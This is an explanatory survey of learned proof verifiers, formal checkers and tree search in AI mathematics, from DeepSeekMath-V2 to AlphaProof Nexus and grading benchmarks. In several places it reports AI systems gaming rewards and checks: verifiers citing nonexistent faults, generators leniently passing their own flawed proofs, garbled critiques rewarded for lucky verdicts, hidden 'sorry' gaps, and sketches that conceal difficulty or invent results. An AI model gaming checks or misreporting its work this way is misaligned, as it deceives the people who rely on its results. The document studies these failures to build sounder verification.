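The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2 in November 2025. A single language model writes proofs, criticises them and repairs them, all in ordinary language. Shao and colleagues started with 17,503 proof problems from contests on a competition-mathematics website. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote candidate proofs, and mathematicians scored a sample of them on three levels:

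- 1 for a complete and rigorous proof with every step justified
- 0.5 for a proof that is sound overall but has minor errors or omits details
- 0 for a proof with a fatal error or a critical gap

Citing a published result doesn't count unless the solution also proves it. That is reasonable in a contest, but would fail most research papers.

The verifier reads a problem and a proof, summarises any faults, and predicts a score s′. If the experts gave the proof a score s, the verifier earns

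$$R_{\text{score}}=1-|s'-s|.$$

Predicting 0 for a proof whose correct score is 0.5 therefore earns half the reward. Training multiplies this reward by a format reward, which is 1 if the response follows the required layout and 0 otherwise.

This reward has a loophole. A verifier can correctly predict 0 for a flawed proof while blaming a fault that isn't there, and still earn everything. DeepSeek's remedy was a meta-verifier, a model that reads the problem, the proof and the critique, and judges whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. Experts graded a set of critiques to train it. Its verdict then became a third factor in the verifier's reward:

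$$R_V=R_{\text{format}}\cdot R_{\text{score}}\cdot R_{\text{meta}}.$$

The average quality of the critiques on held-out data, as rated by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the predicted scores stayed the same. Because the verifier had been trained to get high ratings from the meta-verifier, some of the rise could reflect the meta-verifier's biases rather than better critiques.

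With the verifier in place, DeepSeek could reward a generator for proofs that it scored highly. When Shao and colleagues prompted the generator to write a proof and judge it in the same response, it tended to pass its own work even where the separate verifier easily found flaws. They therefore made self-assessment part of the reward. The generator writes a proof Y and then an analysis Z of that proof, with its own predicted score s′. If s is now the verifier's score for the proof, the total reward is

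$$R=R_{\text{format}}\cdot\bigl(0.76\,s+0.24\,R_{\text{score}}(s',s)\cdot R_{\text{meta}}(Z)\bigr).$$

The following rewards assume that the format is right and that the meta-verifier gives the analysis full marks. (In practice, it would probably mark down an analysis that overlooks a flaw.)

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.88 |
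| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

The model always gets a higher reward for admitting failure than for hiding it, and a still higher reward for fixing the fault. But the verifier's score is always the measure of correctness, so a flawed proof that the verifier accepts can get the full reward.

As the generator improved, its errors became subtler, and the verifier needed new examples to keep up. DeepSeek automated the labelling in three steps:

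1. The verifier writes n separate critiques of a new proof.
2. For each critique that reports a fault, the meta-verifier gives m opinions, and a majority has to confirm the fault.
3. If at least k confirmed critiques give the lowest score that any critique gave, the proof receives that score. If no critique reports a confirmed fault, it receives 1. DeepSeek discards the remaining proofs or sends them to experts.

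The method assumes that confirming a reported fault is easier than finding one. In the last two rounds of training it replaced all human labelling, and Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with expert judgement. Its weak point is the second rule in step 3. If the verifier cannot detect a certain kind of flaw, proofs with that flaw enter the training data as correct.

For the hardest problems, the system begins with 64 proofs and writes 64 critiques of each. Each round, it selects the 64 proofs with the best average scores and pairs each one separately with eight of its critiques, preferring those that report faults. Each pair produces one revised proof, for a total of 512. The search stops when a proof passes all 64 critiques, or after 16 rounds.

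Experts then graded the best proof for each problem. DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six problems from IMO 2025 and four of six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, with partial credit on a fifth. On the 2024 Putnam, a contest for North American undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, against 90 for the best human entrant. Its proofs for the fully solved problems had all passed the 64 critiques, and on the other problems it usually identified real faults in its own proofs. This is good evidence that a learned verifier can distinguish correct proofs from flawed ones in contest mathematics, though it covers only 24 problems. DeepSeek's comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 easier problems is weaker evidence, because its own verifier did the grading.

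### Natural-language verifiers in 2026

NVIDIA entered a system derived from this design in IMO 2026. Moshkov and colleagues report that the official graders gave it 30 points out of 42, one point above the gold-medal cutoff, with full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two. The system used no proof checker, outside tools or internet access.

NVIDIA rewarded its generator only for proofs, dropping the reward for self-assessment. The larger change was to use several models, whereas DeepSeek's final search used one model for both writing and judging. NVIDIA used three versions of its Nemotron 3 Ultra model: the general release, one trained further on worked examples, and one trained further by reinforcement learning. About 70% of the worked examples trained the model to judge proofs or critiques rather than write proofs.

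The three versions together wrote 384 proofs for each problem in the first round, using eight prompts that suggested different strategies. The two specially trained versions then each graded every proof eight times, and the search accepted a proof only if all 16 scores were perfect. If no proof passed, the search sent the best 16 and their critiques back to all three versions for revision. After the search, a separate panel chose among up to three finalists using 48 marks on the olympiad's scale of 0 to 7.

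Moshkov and colleagues measured how different panels would have judged 300 difficult proofs from an earlier run. They counted a proof as correct if a jury of three models from other companies (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) gave it full marks.

| Panel | Perfect scores required | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| General release | 8 of 8 | 31.6% | 22.8% |
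| Reinforcement learning version | 8 of 8 | 12.4% | 64.2% |
| Worked-examples version | 8 of 8 | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| Both trained versions | 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| Both trained versions | 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |
| Both trained versions | 12 of 16 | 25.4% | 30.9% |

NVIDIA accepted the high rate of false rejections because a rejected proof stays in the pool, where the system can revise it or submit it if it finds nothing better, whereas a false acceptance ends the search. Differences in the verifiers' training mattered more than the number of verdicts. On its own, the worked-examples version accepted eight wrong proofs, and the reinforcement learning version rejected six of them. Verdicts from the general release would have removed only two more proofs, both correct.

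None of the three versions caught the last two errors. One was a minor slip, for which the proof lost one mark. The other proof scored 0 because it relied on a false claim about symmetry, yet all three versions had given it a perfect score eight times out of eight. Something similar happened in the contest, where NVIDIA's verifiers and, later, the outside jury both put the total at about 32 points. The two points above the official total came entirely from Problems 3 and 6, where the official graders had given one point each. Moshkov and colleagues call this a shared blind spot. The table may therefore understate false acceptances, since the jury that decided which proofs were correct has blind spots too.

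DeepSeek's meta-verifier has to determine whether a reported fault exists without an expert analysis of the proof. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), a group led by the Shanghai AI Laboratory, give the meta-verifier such an analysis and have it score how well the critique agrees with it. This task is much easier, and the meta-verifier matched human assessors 96.7% of the time. This design requires an expert analysis for every proof in the original training set, about 2,000 in all.

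The labels that Lightman and colleagues used stopped at the first mistake, but these experts read on and separated fatal errors from ones that an author could easily fix. Kong and colleagues found that AI-written proofs often contain a harmless slip well before the fatal error. Most AI-written proofs of hard problems are also wrong, which could teach a verifier to reject everything. Kong and colleagues therefore had models repair flawed proofs using the experts' corrections, which added about 1,200 correct examples. The verifier accepts a proof only if all eight separate passes accept it, and it clearly outperformed GPT-5.5 on held-out proofs.

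*ProofVerifier* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, Peking University, 2026), by contrast, used very little expert time. Three language models gave five verdicts on each proof, and the team kept only proofs on which all five agreed. People checked samples from 30 batches and threw out 12 of the batches entirely. This took under 100 hours, compared with an estimated 1,200 or more for labelling by hand, and produced 20,904 examples. On the team's own 238-proof test, training raised the largest model's accuracy from 72.5% to 82.4%.

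ProofVerifier has no meta-verifier, and its reward depends only on the final verdict, so guessing earns the reward about half the time. In early runs, training reinforced critiques that looped or broke off but happened to give the correct verdict, and the model could collapse within five to ten further steps. The team added a second model that cancels the reward for garbled text. This model doesn't check the mathematics, so a fluent critique that cites a nonexistent error can still earn full reward if its verdict is correct.

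Google DeepMind's Aletheia applies natural-language checking to research mathematics (Feng, 2026, *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*). Google DeepMind (2026) describes it as an agent with a verifier that looks for flaws in candidate solutions and a reviser that then tries to fix them. According to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), Aletheia solved four problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős without human help, and six of the ten in First Proof, a set of research questions whose authors had withheld their solutions. These results are harder to confirm than contest scores. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which covers its own attempts at the same ten problems, notes that correctness is hard to establish there without expert review.

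Some newer agents use a learned verifier during the search as well as at the end. *Turing Agent* (2026) describes one called Danus, in which many workers share a store of established claims and a separate natural-language verifier reviews each entry. This lets the workers build a long argument in pieces, but if the verifier accepts a false claim, the error can spread to all the work that builds on it.

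Research proofs also leave a lot unstated, which can cause false rejections. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tested a step-by-step checking agent on a valid proof by Aletheia, and in all three runs the agent failed to validate it. One obstacle was an unstated assumption of linearity. When given that assumption and a sketch of the solution, the agent still objected to a step because it had found a different form of the same series expansion in a web search. It then correctly withdrew the objection.

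## The case for steering with a learned score and deciding with a proof checker

A learned verifier can guide the search by scoring unfinished proofs or possible next steps, while a proof checker alone decides what to accept. Supporters argue that a wrong score then wastes time but cannot get a false theorem accepted.

Suppose a generator has ten strategies for proving a theorem and only one can work. The score sends a share w of the attempts to that strategy, and each of those attempts independently has a chance q of producing a complete proof. The average number of attempts needed to get a proof past the checker is

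$$\frac{1}{wq}.$$

With q at 5%, finding a proof takes 200 attempts on average if they are spread evenly across the strategies. A good score that sends half of the attempts to the right strategy cuts this to 40, and a misleading score that sends only 1% there raises it to 2,000. The resulting proof is equally sound in all three cases. But real searches are limited, and with 500 attempts, the even spread has a 92% chance of finding a proof while the misleading score has only a 22% chance. A bad score therefore leaves more problems unsolved as well as slowing the search.

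This idea predates today's language models. *TacticToe* (2018) describes a prover whose learned predictions could fail, lead in the wrong direction or loop, so its search needed a way to backtrack. *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (2022) combined a language model's suggestions with learned estimates of which goals the system could prove.

### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof is the best-known example. *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (Google DeepMind, 2024) describes it as a language model coupled with AlphaZero, the algorithm that had taught itself chess, shogi and Go. The paper on its methods was published on 12 November 2025 (Nature Asia, 2025), sixteen months after the contest that made it famous. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) presents an open system that closely follows AlphaProof's search.

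AlphaProof treats proving as a single-player game. The state is the list of goals still to prove, and a move is a Lean tactic. Lean runs the tactic and returns either an error or the goals that remain. A policy network suggests tactics for a state, and a value network estimates how far the state is from a finished proof. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), the policy starts by imitating human proofs from libraries such as Mathlib.

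Unlike a chess move, a tactic can leave several positions that all have to be won. In the earlier proof that q and p both hold, `constructor` leaves two goals, and the search can work on each separately. The search tree therefore has two kinds of node. At an OR node the system chooses among tactics and needs only one to succeed, while at an AND node it has to prove every subgoal. Once all the branches are closed, the reward is

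$$r=-d,$$

where d is the depth of the proof tree, meaning the number of tactics on its longest branch. The script for q ∧ p has three tactics but a depth of two, so it earns −2. This favours short proofs that split into independent parts.

The value network predicts the same quantity for an unfinished branch. *Reap* (2026), which adapts AlphaProof's search to run inside Lean, rates a split by its hardest unsolved subgoal. If one tactic leaves two goals that seem to need three and nine more steps, the estimate is nine steps, not twelve. A tactic that leaves a single goal needing seven steps would rate better.

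The search repeats three phases:

1. **Selection.** Starting at the theorem, the search moves down the tree, balancing branches that look promising against ones it has seldom tried.
2. **Expansion.** The policy proposes tactics for the goal it reaches. Lean runs them at once, and the search discards any that fail.
3. **Backpropagation.** The search uses the result to update the estimates on the path back to the theorem.

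AlphaProof can also return to a goal later and sample new tactics. Otherwise, if the first batch lacked the right tactic, the search could never find a proof through that goal.

For training, a version of Gemini translated about a million problems into Lean, and AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove them. Each proof that Lean verified became training data. A mistaken value estimate therefore could not turn an invalid proof into a training example, whereas DeepSeekMath-V2's generator could earn a reward for a proof whose flaws its verifier missed. Mistranslated problems presumably did little harm, since Lean still checked each proof against the translated statement.

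AlphaProof also trained during the contest. For a problem it couldn't solve, it generated variations, trained on the proofs it found for them, and continued until it could solve the original. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* calls this test-time reinforcement learning.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, people translated the problems into Lean by hand. Some problems required an answer as well as a proof, such as all pairs of numbers with a certain property. *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (Wieser, 2025), a thread on Lean's community chat, includes the published paper's account of how Gemini 1.5 Pro produced hundreds of candidate answers. The correct one was among them for every problem that needed it. AlphaProof could tolerate the wrong guesses because it accepted an answer only with a proof.

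It solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including one that only five contestants had solved. A separate system solved the geometry problem, and neither solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 points, at the top of the silver-medal range. One solution took minutes and others took up to three days, while contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours.

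That result is now dated. In 2026 Google DeepMind ran AlphaProof's tree search alone on nine research problems that a newer system had solved, and the search solved none of them.

### From tree search to proof-writing agents

Many newer provers write whole proofs or large parts of them instead of choosing one tactic at a time. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) notes that some of these provers replace explicit search with reasoning inside the model. The model still guides the work, but there may be no separate value score to inspect.

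ByteDance's Seed-Prover is one of the strongest of these. Kripner and Straka put its score on MiniF2F, a standard set of formal contest problems, at 99.6%, against 50.8% for their own small tree-search system. They say Seed-Prover makes heavy use of Lean's feedback. Its successor, Seed-Prover 1.5, learned to call tools during training and solved 11 of the 12 problems on the 2025 Putnam, according to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification*. AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent each solved all 12. Numina-Lean-Agent is built on Claude Code, with extra tools for Lean.

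Harmonic's Aristotle uses an explicit tree search to try to replace every `sorry` in a block of Lean code with a proof (*Aristotle*, 2025). One model both suggests tactics and estimates the value of each state. Its input is the current goals, the proof so far and, if available, a proof in ordinary language. A mistake in the ordinary-language proof may misdirect the search, but Lean still has to accept the result. Aristotle reached gold-medal standard on the 2025 Olympiad problems.

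*OpenProver* (2026) follows a stricter order. It first looks for a proof in ordinary language, then formalises it in Lean and uses the error messages to make repairs. If formalising exposes a flaw in the argument, the system can revise the ordinary-language proof.

### Open problems and AI raters

*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov et al., 2026) reports the largest test of this approach on research problems. The Google DeepMind system it describes, AlphaProof Nexus, uses Gemini 3.1 Pro to write and revise proof sketches, which are Lean files that compile but may still contain gaps marked `sorry`. The full version can send these gaps to AlphaProof, which returns a proof, a disproof or a failure message. A disproof is especially useful because it shows that the plan depends on a false claim.

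One of the problems concerns two sets of numbers, those with only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 and those with only 0 and 1 in base 4. Paul Erdős and his collaborators had asked whether the sums of a number from each set have positive lower density, roughly whether they make up at least some fixed share of the whole numbers up to any large limit. In an example run, the agent guessed that they don't and put most of the difficulty into one lemma. AlphaProof proved three simpler lemmas but failed on that one. The agent then broke the hard lemma into smaller claims about powers of 3 that are close to powers of 4, and AlphaProof proved them all.

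Lean can't rank unfinished sketches by promise, since it reports only whether they compile and which goals remain. Tsoukalas and colleagues therefore had a cheaper model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, compare seven sketches at a time. The system turns these rankings into Elo ratings, like those of chess players, and considers the top 64 sketches for further work. It chooses among them by

$$q+0.2\,\frac{\sqrt{V}}{v+1},$$

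where q is the sketch's rating on a scale from 0 to 1, v is the number of times the system has already chosen it, and V is the total for all 64. Suppose V is 100. A favourite with q = 1 and 30 visits scores 1.06, while an untried sketch with q = 0.3 scores 2.3 and goes first. After two visits the weaker sketch drops to 0.97, behind the favourite. A low rating therefore doesn't prevent a sketch from getting a chance, provided that it stays in the top 64.

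The full system solved 9 of 353 Erdős problems, for a few hundred dollars each. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of integer sequences. A separate tool, SafeVerify, checked that each finished proof matched the original Lean statement and used no forbidden axioms. Experts still had to confirm that the Lean statements of the Erdős problems matched the original questions.

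The failures are good evidence that the raters shouldn't make the final decision. Tsoukalas and colleagues examined the highest-rated sketches for a random sample of unsolved problems. Many hid the main difficulty in a lemma that restated the theorem, slightly reworded, and ended in `sorry`. Others relied on invented results presented as known ones. The raters had been instructed to mark down sketches that left the central idea unproved, yet these were still among the highest rated. Some might have passed as proofs if a learned verifier had made the final decision, but with a proof checker they remained unfinished.

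It's less clear how much the ratings helped. A basic agent with neither ratings nor AlphaProof, which revised its sketches using Lean's error messages, also solved all nine problems. The full system was two to five times cheaper on two of the harder problems but cost about twice as much on most of the others. Adding AlphaProof to the basic agent without the ratings didn't match the full system on those two, so the shared pool of rated sketches probably accounts for much of the saving. The comparison covers only problems the full system had already solved, so it can't show whether the basic agent would have solved others.

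There is similar doubt about value scores in tree search. Kripner and Straka note that the BFS-Prover paper found that a simple best-first search, with no learned value model, could beat more elaborate tree search when the policy was a large pretrained model. It remains open whether this also holds for a search like AlphaProof's, which splits proofs into separate goals.

### Tree search on an equal budget

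*Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (Vamshi and Yang, August 2026) gives a more controlled comparison, because it kept each prover model fixed and changed only how the model used its attempts. The search builds a tree of proof plans in ordinary language. In each of four rounds, it picks a promising plan, proposes four possible next steps, and has the prover write complete Lean proofs based on each one. A step's reward is a language model's average rating of it plus the share of the resulting proofs that compile, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

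With the search, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B solved 84.2% of MiniF2F problems using 32 attempts each, compared with 82.4% for plain sampling, in which the model writes each proof separately. With 64 attempts, the search solved 85.6%, more than the 84.7% that plain sampling solved with 256. On 659 problems from past Putnam contests, the search solved 26 with 32 attempts each, and plain sampling solved 18. The search also used about a third fewer tokens because proofs written from a plan were shorter.

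The learned rating may not have caused these gains. When Vamshi and Yang removed the compilation results from the reward and kept only the rating, the search scored 81.6%, slightly below plain sampling. A second prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, fell from 77.1% to 73.7%, also below plain sampling. This is puzzling because the compilation part of the reward is zero until a complete proof compiles, and by then the problem is solved, so it shouldn't affect how quickly the search finds its first proof.

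Another experiment is better evidence that the rating matters. Goedel-Prover still wrote the plans and proofs, but using DeepSeek's model to rate the steps raised the score from 84.2% to 86.1%, while using a third model, Kimina-Prover, lowered it to 82.7%.

The study also shows that the final check must be complete. During the search, a proof counted as successful if it compiled and its text contained no `sorry`. Vamshi and Yang then ran `#print axioms` on every successful proof and found that some of DeepSeek's Putnam proofs depended on a hidden `sorry` that the tactic `apply?` had introduced.

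| Method | Attempts per problem | Problems solved before audit | Problems solved after audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 32 | 13 | 9 |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 16 |
| Plain sampling | 128 | 18 | 10 |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 25 |

Tree search kept its lead after the audit. It lost more proofs than plain sampling, but at 128 attempts the share lost was almost the same, 43% against 44%. Vamshi and Yang don't attribute the invalid proofs to the search, and they found none from the other two models. Kripner and Straka used a tool for running Lean interactively that accepted some invalid proofs, so they exported each proof as ordinary Lean code and checked it again. A quick check is enough to guide a search, but a complete check at the end is needed to ensure that errors waste only time.

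### Missing statements and neglected branches

A proof checker can't make the final decision until someone has written a formal statement of the problem. Of the more than 1,200 Erdős problems in the online catalogue, Tsoukalas and colleagues attempted only the 353 with Lean versions in a public collection. They succeeded mostly in areas such as combinatorics and number theory, where Lean's library is well developed. The proof must also be formalised, which *OpenProver* warns is often harder than finding it in ordinary language. A system can therefore find a correct argument but return nothing because it can't formalise it.

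Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer*, bring formal checking closer to ordinary language with PROOF-R1, a system that solves logic problems one step at a time. An automated solver tests whether the facts cited for a step could all be true while its conclusion was false. If so, later steps can't use that conclusion. For example, the solver would reject the inference that Alex lacks access to a building because Alex isn't a manager, when engineers have access too. But the problems come with their premises already written in formal logic, so the method doesn't remove the need for translation.

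The other main weakness is that the right branch can receive too few attempts if it scores poorly. In AlphaProof Nexus, a sketch ranked outside the top 64 gets no further work unless its rating recovers, even if the idea behind it is good. The policy can also narrow the search too early. In one of Kripner and Straka's runs, repeated suggestions left 32% of nodes with fewer distinct tactics than intended. Forcing more variety in how tactics began raised the success rate by two percentage points on a small search budget.

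*Compile to Compress* (2026) addresses starvation by giving every node some chance of selection. It uses a softmax rule, which in its simplest form chooses node i with probability

$$\frac{e^{V_i}}{\sum_j e^{V_j}},$$

where Vᵢ is the node's learned value. The search will therefore reach every node eventually, but this may take far longer than any budget allows. With two branches, if the correct one scores 5 points lower, the system has a 93% chance of trying it at least once in 400 selections. If it scores 10 points lower, the chance is under 2%.

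## Is judging a proof easier than writing one?

A learned verifier helps only if it judges candidates better than the generator produces them. Researchers call this advantage the generator–verifier gap, and the case for learned verifiers assumes that it is large. One argument for this is that a critic can reject a bad proof by finding a single error, whereas an author has to get every step right. The argument doesn't extend to accepting a good proof, because the critic then has to check every step too.

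### Defining the gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define the gap as the accuracy gained by letting a verifier filter or reweight a generator's outputs. If J(G) is the average accuracy of a generator G, and J(G_V) is its accuracy after a verifier V has made its selection, then

$$\text{gap}(G,V)=J(G_V)-J(G).$$

One model can play both roles, and the gap is then what it gains by judging its own work.

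Suppose a model writes ten proofs for a problem and four are right. It then judges them, accepting three of the four right proofs and two of the six wrong ones. Three of the five accepted proofs are right, so accuracy rises from 40% to 60% and the gap is 20 points. In terms of the true acceptance rate τ, the false acceptance rate f and the probability p that a proof is right, the gap on a single problem is

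$$\frac{p(1-p)(\tau-f)}{\tau p+f(1-p)}.$$

The gap is positive only if the judge accepts correct proofs more often than incorrect ones, so a judge that accepts every proof has a gap of zero.

The gap can never exceed 1 − p, so there is little to gain when the generator is nearly always right. If the acceptance rates stay the same but nine in ten proofs are right, the gap shrinks to about 5 points. Song and colleagues therefore also report a relative gap, which divides the gain by the largest gain possible. The relative gap is 33% in the earlier example and 53% in this one.

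### Complete proofs and proofs with steps left out

For formal proofs, the gap is large because of how checking works. The time a checker needs depends on the length of the written proof and the calculations in it, not on how hard the proof was to find. For example, con-leche took just over three minutes to check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A sound checker also accepts no wrong proofs, so if it accepts any proofs at all, the gap is 1 − p, the maximum.

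Judging a proof in ordinary language isn't necessarily easier than writing one, because authors leave out steps that readers have to supply. To prove that n³ − n is always divisible by 6, a mathematician might write only that it equals (n − 1)n(n + 1), a product of three consecutive numbers. The reader has to add that one of the three is divisible by 3, that at least one is even, and that a number divisible by both 2 and 3 is divisible by 6. The judge has to find a small proof for each of these steps. In research mathematics, the missing steps can be much larger. Errors can also be hard to spot. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) points out that after one false intermediate claim, every later step can be locally valid, with no visible sign that the proof has failed.

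Even when checking is quick in principle, a model may be unable to do it. Song and colleagues gave language models from 2023 and 2024 small sudoku puzzles, which are much easier to check than to solve. Among the Qwen-2 models, the largest solved 9% of the puzzles on average, and filtering its answers by its own judgement added 17 percentage points. The three smaller models gained almost nothing from filtering. On trivia questions, the gain was under one point for every Qwen-2 model, probably because recognising the right answer takes the same knowledge as giving it.

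### Grading benchmarks

Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, tested AI models as judges of 1,000 AI-written solutions to olympiad-level problems. Experts had marked each solution from 0 to 7. The models had to place each one in one of four classes, from correct to incorrect, without a reference solution. The classes were about equal in size, so guessing would score around 25%. The best model, OpenAI's o3, scored 54%.

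The same team's automatic grader did much better at comparing models. Its average marks for 14 models correlated strongly with the experts' averages (0.96 on easier problems, 0.93 on harder ones). The grader had a reference solution and marking guidelines, and averaging over 30 problems cancels out many individual mistakes. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) also reports close agreement between automatic scores and those of experts grading blind. Such averages are good enough for ranking models, but a system that has to accept or reject a single proof depends on the individual verdict. Luong and colleagues found that their grader sometimes missed high-level logical errors or marked down correct but unconventional solutions.

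For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians label 1,860 steps in 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for recent contest problems. The labelling took more than 500 hours. A step counted as wrong if it contained a mistake, lacked sufficient support or relied on an earlier mistake. Of the 29 verifiers tested, GPT-5 did best, with an average of 87% across right and wrong steps. The weaker verifiers erred by passing nearly every step.

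The table separates the two kinds of error where the published figures allow it. The rates for steps and for the ProofVerifier model are calculated from averages in the two papers.

| Judge | Material | Wrong work accepted | Right work rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | final answers, with the correct answer supplied | 0.4% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | steps of contest solutions | 21% | 12% |
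| Claude Sonnet 4 | steps of contest solutions | 56% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | steps of contest solutions | 86% | 2% |
| ProofVerifier's 8-billion-parameter model, before training | whole proofs | 56% | 9% |
| The same model after training | whole proofs | 43% | 10% |
| GPT-5 | 48 proofs, all wrong | 15% | – |

The first row, from Luong and colleagues, shows how much easier judging is when it only requires comparing two answers.

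The ProofVerifier rows show that training made Yang and colleagues' smallest model better at catching wrong proofs and left it about as good at passing right ones. How useful these rates are depends on what share of the proofs are right. In the team's test set, 59% of all proofs are right, as are 75% of those the trained model accepts. If only one proof in ten were right, as on a hard problem, 19% of the accepted proofs would be right.

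The GPT-5 row is an example of this. Mahdavi and colleagues wanted to automate their grading of 48 proofs of two very hard olympiad problems, written by the weaker model GPT-OSS. GPT-5's accuracy was 85%, but all seven proofs it accepted had critical errors. Neither a reference solution nor a majority vote over five judgements fixed the problem.

### What a high score can hide

Some judges may score well without following the mathematics. Mahdavi and colleagues wrote a rule for grading proofs in the Open Proof Corpus, a widely used set of human-graded AI proofs. The rule marks a proof right only if its text contains three hyphens in a row and the problem doesn't contain the word "triangle". It was correct 65% of the time, compared with 61% for GPT-4.1. It works because language models often fail at geometry, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more correct proofs than the others,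 separate sections with hyphens.

A proof's style can also mislead a trained judge. Yang and colleagues made versions of their test set in different styles, and their smallest trained model's accuracy was 77% on the original, 69% on the textbook versions and 58% on proofs in the style of a mathematics forum.

For the newest of these benchmarks, *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and added errors that should lower the score by a known number of points, producing 48 flawed or partly flawed solutions. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0 is what chance would give, and large disagreements count more than small ones. Two experts agreed at 0.76. Every language model stayed below 0.70 with a reference solution and marking scheme, and the best reached 0.53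 without them.

Even with the marking scheme, three of the four models with detailed results gave marks that were too high, by 1.4 to 2.2 points out of 7 on average. The fourth, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, gave marks that were slightly too low. Ospanov and colleagues reduced the over-marking by having a model argue for each possible mark and then repeatedly rate how fair those arguments were. This raised Gemini 3 Pro's agreement with the experts from 0.45 to 0.63, but the method needs a reference solution, which a new theorem doesn't have.

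The test is small, and Pandit and colleagues had avoided planted errors because such errors may not resemble the ones models make on their own. Most models in these tests date from 2025 or early 2026, so the strongest current ones may do better.

Disagreement among human graders limits what any of these benchmarks can measure. In *IMProofBench* (2025), which uses research-level problems, pairs of graders agreed 94% of the time on whether the end result was correct, but only 67% on whether the solution contained incorrect logic. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) calls proof verification one of the main bottlenecks in using language models for research mathematics, and describes a test that avoids this problem. Models are asked to try to prove a false statement. Any claimed proof must be wrong, so the judge only has to recognise whether the model claimed one.

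### Better generators and self-judgement

If the verifier stays the same, the gap tends to shrink as the generator improves. Song and colleagues found this when they paired models of different sizes from the Llama-2 and Qwen-2 families. The gap grew with the size of the verifier but shrank with the size of the generator, because larger generators made errors that were harder to detect. Pandit and colleagues saw a similar pattern in newer models. All three models they studied as judges caught errors most easily in solutions by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest generator.

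A developer who improves the generator can usually improve the verifier as well. When Song and colleagues had each model judge its own answers, reasoning before it gave a score, the relative gap grew with training compute. Stronger models were therefore better at finding the mistakes they still made, at least on the school and competition problems in that study. Pandit and colleagues found that the best verifiers were roughly the best problem solvers, and suggest that a judge may need some level of solving ability.

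They also compared how many steps each model got right with how many it judged correctly when it graded its own solutions. The second figure was higher on nearly every problem, and they see this as reason for optimism about verification. However, the first figure is a low baseline, because a model that marked all its own steps as correct would match it without detecting a single error.

Models also tend to judge their own work leniently. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 93% of the correct steps in its own solutions but 85% of those in GPT-5's, and it missed errors most often in its own work. This suggests favouritism, but Gemini's errors may just be harder to spot, since GPT-5 also missed errors most often in Gemini's solutions. DeepSeek had found that DeepSeekMath-V2's generator was similarly lenient when grading its own proofs. In Song and colleagues' study, models most often gave their own answers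 10 out of 10.

Training a model on its own solutions can also shrink the gap between how well it judges and how well it writes. Song and colleagues trained each of four models on the school arithmetic solutions it had judged correct, then repeated the process. Within two or three rounds, the gap was close to zero for all four, regardless of size. Accuracy on a single attempt had risen, but the share of problems solved at least once in many attempts had fallen, perhaps because the models rejected correct answers that they rarely produced.

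### Combining weak verifiers

Asking the same model for more verdicts doesn't necessarily help. Pandit and colleagues had a small open model, gpt-oss-20B, judge each solution up to 16 times with little reasoning and took a majority vote on each step, but this was no better than a single verdict. Having the model judge each solution once, but with long reasoning, raised its score from 60 to 71, on a scale where random guessing gets 50.

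Different models can correct one another's mistakes. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* presents Weaver, a method that combines up to 33 reward models and judges and gives more weight to the accurate ones. Identifying the accurate ones is difficult without a large set of labeled answers. If two verifiers make mistakes independently, how often they agree depends only on their error rates and on how common correct answers are. Weaver estimates how common correct answers are from a labeled sample of about 1% of the questions, then infers each verifier's accuracy from how often each pair agrees.

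The test used four sets of mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions, with 100 answers to each question from Llama 3.3 70B.

| Way of choosing an answer | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% |
| Simple average of ten leading reward models | 69.1% |
| Majority vote among the answers | 72.2% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Perfect selection (coverage) | 91.9% |

Weaver has a gap of 19 points by Song and colleagues' definition. The Weaver paper uses "gap" to mean the difference between a method's accuracy and its coverage, which is only 4 points here, so a smaller gap is better in that paper. When the system used self-verification instead, its accuracy stayed within one point of the first answer's accuracy on all four sets.

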